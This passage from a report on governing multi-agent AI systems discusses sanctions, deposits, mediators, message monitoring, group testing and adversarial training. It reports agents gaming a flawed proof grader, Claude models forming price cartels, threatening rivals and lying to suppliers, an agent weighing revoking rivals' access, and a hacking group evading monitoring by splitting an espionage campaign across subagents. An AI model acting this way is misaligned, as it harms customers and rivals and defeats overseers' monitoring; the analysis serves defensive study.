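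Crediting every valid proof that arrived before a deadline would remove this pressure, but the organisers would have to stop agents from copying accepted proofs from the library and submitting them as their own. They could do this by keeping proofs private until the deadline, but agents would then learn less from one another.

The organisers could also repair the grader. Its filter blocked only four Lean commands, not including the one for redefining notation. According to The Next Web, the DeepMind researchers consider patching a cat-and-mouse game in which exploiters are faster and more persistent. That is a good reason not to rely on patches alone, but a known flaw is still worth fixing when exploiting it earns credit for almost half of the problems.

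The researchers instead borrow from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people govern shared resources. They treat the library as a commons that needs rules its users can help make and *graduated sanctions*, penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences. DeepMind's experiment didn't test such sanctions, because only the flawed grader enforced the ban on cheating.

Graduated sanctions make sense when detection is unreliable. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of honest submissions and catches 80% of dishonest ones. Over 50 submissions, an honest agent has a 64% chance of at least one false flag, so a ban after the first flag would remove most honest agents. A ban after three flags would remove about 8% of them. An agent that always cheated would still be banned after about four submissions on average.

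However, a three-flag rule would have been too slow for DeepMind's swarm, where each cheating agent needed only two or three false proofs. The organisers would have had to cancel each false proof and reopen the problem immediately, even if they increased the agent's penalty more slowly.

Some evidence suggests that agents respond to possible punishment. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, agents could report one another for unfair behaviour. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 noted that the rules didn't seem to prohibit price coordination, then joined a cartel and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. In another case, it declined to collude because that was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks the model usually declined out of fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave ethical reasons. If so, sanctions could deter a model like Opus 4.8, but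 only while it believes that someone will enforce them.

The power to exclude an agent should belong to someone who isn't competing with it, because agents can use sanctions to protect a cartel as well as a fair rule. Opus 4.8 frequently threatened other sellers with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices. In the fight over the Python program, a Mythos Preview agent considered revoking its rivals' access. It recognised that this could harm real colleagues but weighed that against an endless conflict.

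Agents could still help make the rules. More of the agents that noticed DeepMind's exploit objected to it than used it, so a vote among them would probably have gone against cheating. But an owner could win such a vote by starting more copies of its agents. In a deployment with several owners, giving each owner one vote would prevent this. The owners would also need to agree on someone to hold deposits and hear appeals.

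Writing roles into the prompts may not be enough. In Anthropic's game-building project, some groups of agents were told which teams to form. In others, one agent was chief executive and the rest were told to take assignments from it. Neither arrangement made much difference compared with telling the agents to form teams and work together.

### Binding agreements and mediators

An enforceable agreement can make a promise credible in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cheap talk cannot. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Before they play, each agrees to put up a deposit of 3 points, which it loses if it defects. Defecting now earns 2 points instead of 5 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of 1 against a defector, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Any deposit above 2 points would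 work.

A deposit can enforce an agreement only if someone can tell who defected and the agents care about losing the deposit. The agents must also have the right to make the agreement, which they lacked for the tournament that settled the fight over the Python program. A deposit could also force drink sellers to keep a price floor at their customers' expense, so an operator would need to decide in advance which kinds of agreement its agents can sign.

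A *mediator* can remove the need for checking afterwards by acting for the agents. Suppose a program plays the same game for any agent that hands over its decision. If both agents hand over, the program cooperates for both, and each gets 3 points. If only one does, the program defects for that agent, so an outsider that defects gets only 1. Handing over the decision is never worse than playing alone, since it earns 1 against an outsider that defects and 5 against one that cooperates.

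A mediator might also help with the failures Yao and colleagues found in their resource game, where agents settled for mediocre plans or agreed on a plan and then didn't follow it. A program with access to both agents' projects could calculate the best joint plan and submit both sets of purchases. The agents could still lie to it about how much each project was worth, and they would have to trust whoever wrote it. When agents have conflicting instructions from different users, the mediator should probably be a person with authority over the dispute. Some of the agents in Anthropic's experiment asked for such a person to step in.

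### Watching messages

Results from Buscemi and colleagues suggest that a rule for monitoring agents that exchange messages can fail on one model if it was learned from another. They measured cooperation in the last round of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When GPT-4o played both a cooperative and a selfish agent, the two cooperated 53% of the time with English messages and 19% with numbers. Two selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated less with English messages (18%) than with numbers (96%).

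The messages themselves were more consistent. Buscemi and colleagues measured their *entropy*, which is high when a sender uses many symbols about equally often and low when it keeps repeating a few. If symbol *i* appears with probability *p*ᵢ and there are *m* possible symbols, the normalised entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *m*.

A source that uses each of the ten digits equally often scores 1. One that sends "5" 80% of the time and "1" otherwise scores 0.22.

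Numbers written by the models always scored lower than random numbers from a program, which scored close to 1 in every case. When the researchers told agents in one-shot games to communicate with ordinary decimal numbers, each model's five most frequent numbers made up 65% to 100% of its output, depending on the game. In one version of Snowdrift, the most common exchange between GPT-4o agents was a row of 3s from the cooperative agent, answered by a row of 5s from the selfish one. Joint cooperation earned three points, and defecting alone earned five. The researchers recommend that monitors use random messages as the baseline.

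This kind of fingerprint doesn't prove that agents are coordinating. Models also produced patterns when the researchers asked only for random numbers, and for Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 these sometimes overlapped with the patterns in their intended messages. Honest reports of what jobs need would have patterns too, because agents wouldn't choose those numbers at random. The fingerprint was much weaker in GPT-4o's hexadecimal messages (numbers written in base 16), where the five most common symbols made up at most 18% of the total in one-shot games.

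A monitor could still use low entropy as a reason to look more closely, ideally after measuring what the same model normally writes for the same task. Buscemi and colleagues studied signals they had asked for, so their results don't show how often agents invent such signals unprompted. Agents may also hide information in ordinary-looking text, which a monitor that takes each message at face value will miss.

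Monitors also need to check how agents' tasks fit together, because reading each agent's work separately can miss a harmful plan split into harmless-looking tasks. Anderson describes a hacking group that got past Anthropic's monitoring by dividing an espionage campaign this way among different Claude subagents.

He also recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from another developer, because copies tend to fail in the same way. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful plans when its errors are independent of the agent's. If it also shares the agent's blind spot in 20% of cases and misses all of those, it will miss 28% overall. A model from another developer may still share some blind spots, since developers train on overlapping text.

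### Testing groups

Tests of single agents can miss how a group behaves. Anderson cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who showed that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model working alone. Yet in August 2026, he could find few group tests in developers' published safety reports. Some included Vending-Bench Arena, and Claude Opus 5's report included a few basic tests of what groups can do.

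The number of agents also matters. In Anthropic's game-building project, the share of proposed changes that agents completed fell as groups grew from 10 to 80, and it fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A test with 10 agents would therefore have overestimated the share completed in a deployment with 80.

A large group is also more likely to contain an agent that makes a rare discovery. If each agent has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in a grader, testing 20 agents one at a time will reveal the flaw 18% of the time. A group of 100 will find it 63% of the time and will also show whether the method spreads. But large groups are expensive, and an operator would need several runs, with the mixture of models and the channels it plans to use, to tell how often a problem will occur.

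Combining models from different families can reduce shared mistakes, but it also brings risks. In Zhang's programming tasks, mixed teams diagnosed more contradictions than teams of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Diner's Dilemma, however, a lone Llama agent lost out to the other models. The benefit of mixing models therefore depends on which ones an operator combines and what they can gain from one another.

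### Training agents to resist without attacking

Developers want agents that accept legitimate instructions and resist exploitation without exploiting others. Anthropic's experience suggests these aims can conflict. The company trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic left this training out of the next model after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour.

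In vending tests of Opus 4.8, Andon Labs found none of the deception or attempts to gain power that it had seen in recent Claude models, although the model still formed some cartels. But Opus 4.8 was easier to cheat than Opus 4.7. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and agreed to pay suppliers about twice as much.

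Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of Anthropic's safety report for that model, describes a similar pattern. The model was more honest, with about a fifth as many dishonest reports on coding work, but it was worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in text an agent will read. Mowshowitz gives figures of 0.26% for Opus 4.8 and 0.07% for Opus 4.7. If these are success rates per attempt, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 93% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic still considers Opus 4.8 more resistant than competing models.

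Mowshowitz strongly suspects that removing the adversarial training caused the decline. This is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways. Andon Labs first ran Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, where it used about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7 and had to compress its memory more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7, so some of its poor decisions may have come from forgetting. Mowshowitz also describes a different pattern when the model used a web browser, so the decline wasn't uniform.

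An agent can refuse to pay a fraudulent supplier without lying to anyone. The misbehaviour in Opus 4.7 doesn't show that a model has to be aggressive to protect itself, because Anthropic had combined adversarial training with training in business skills, and the business training may have taught the deception. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was the best model both at coping with a lying source and at reaching truces, so a model can be both resistant and restrained, at least in those settings.

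Andon Labs considers a later model, Claude Fable 5, a step back towards the earlier ones. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that the model lied to suppliers about having competing quotes and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock.

Training agents to work together has risks too. OpenAI believes training models as subagents contributed to the unauthorised collaboration before the Hugging Face attack. Anderson warns that an agent trained to defer to peers may abandon its own task for the group's, while one trained to resist them may become harder for its operator to correct. If developers reward agents for their individual share of a group's work, the agents have a reason to hide their contributions from one another or claim too much credit. If bad behaviour still earns a high reward, adding another model to penalise it may only teach agents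 to hide it better.

Until training can produce agents with the right balance, operators can divide the work between models. Mowshowitz suggests using Opus 4.7 subagents where prompt injection is a particular concern. In a shared deployment, a model more resistant to injection could read messages from outsiders and extract the facts before a more honest model decides what to do. But the resistant model would then control what the honest model sees, so the operator would need to check its reports.

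The table sets out where each measure acts, the most relevant evidence and its main weakness.

| Measure | What it changes | Most relevant evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed channels | Whether a message arrives | OpenAI's agents rebuilt a board after losing one | Agents may find channels that nobody watches |
| Open, recorded channels | Who can see and challenge a message | DeepMind's objectors found the fraud in shared files | Harmful methods spread through them too |
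| Signatures and marked instructions | How a receiver reads a message | A check at the tool blocked invalid proofs for Zhu and colleagues | A true identity can lend weight to a false claim |
| Reputation | What a sender loses later by lying | Theory of repeated games | New names, and better enforcement of cartels |
| Credit for every valid result | The gain from submitting first | First-to-submit rules put pressure on DeepMind's honest agents | Agents may copy results |
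| Graduated sanctions | The gain from repeated cheating | Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided collusion because of the risk | Cheats may finish before penalties grow |
| Deposits and mediators | The gain from breaking a promise | Calculations from simple games | They can enforce harmful agreements |
| Message monitoring | Whether anyone notices coordination | Buscemi and colleagues found patterns in all four models | Patterns don't prove coordination |
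| Group tests | What an operator knows before deployment | Anthropic's older models did worse in larger groups | Cost, and differences from real use |
| Training against exploitation | How an agent responds | Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to cheat than Opus 4.7 | It may teach aggression or resistance to correction |
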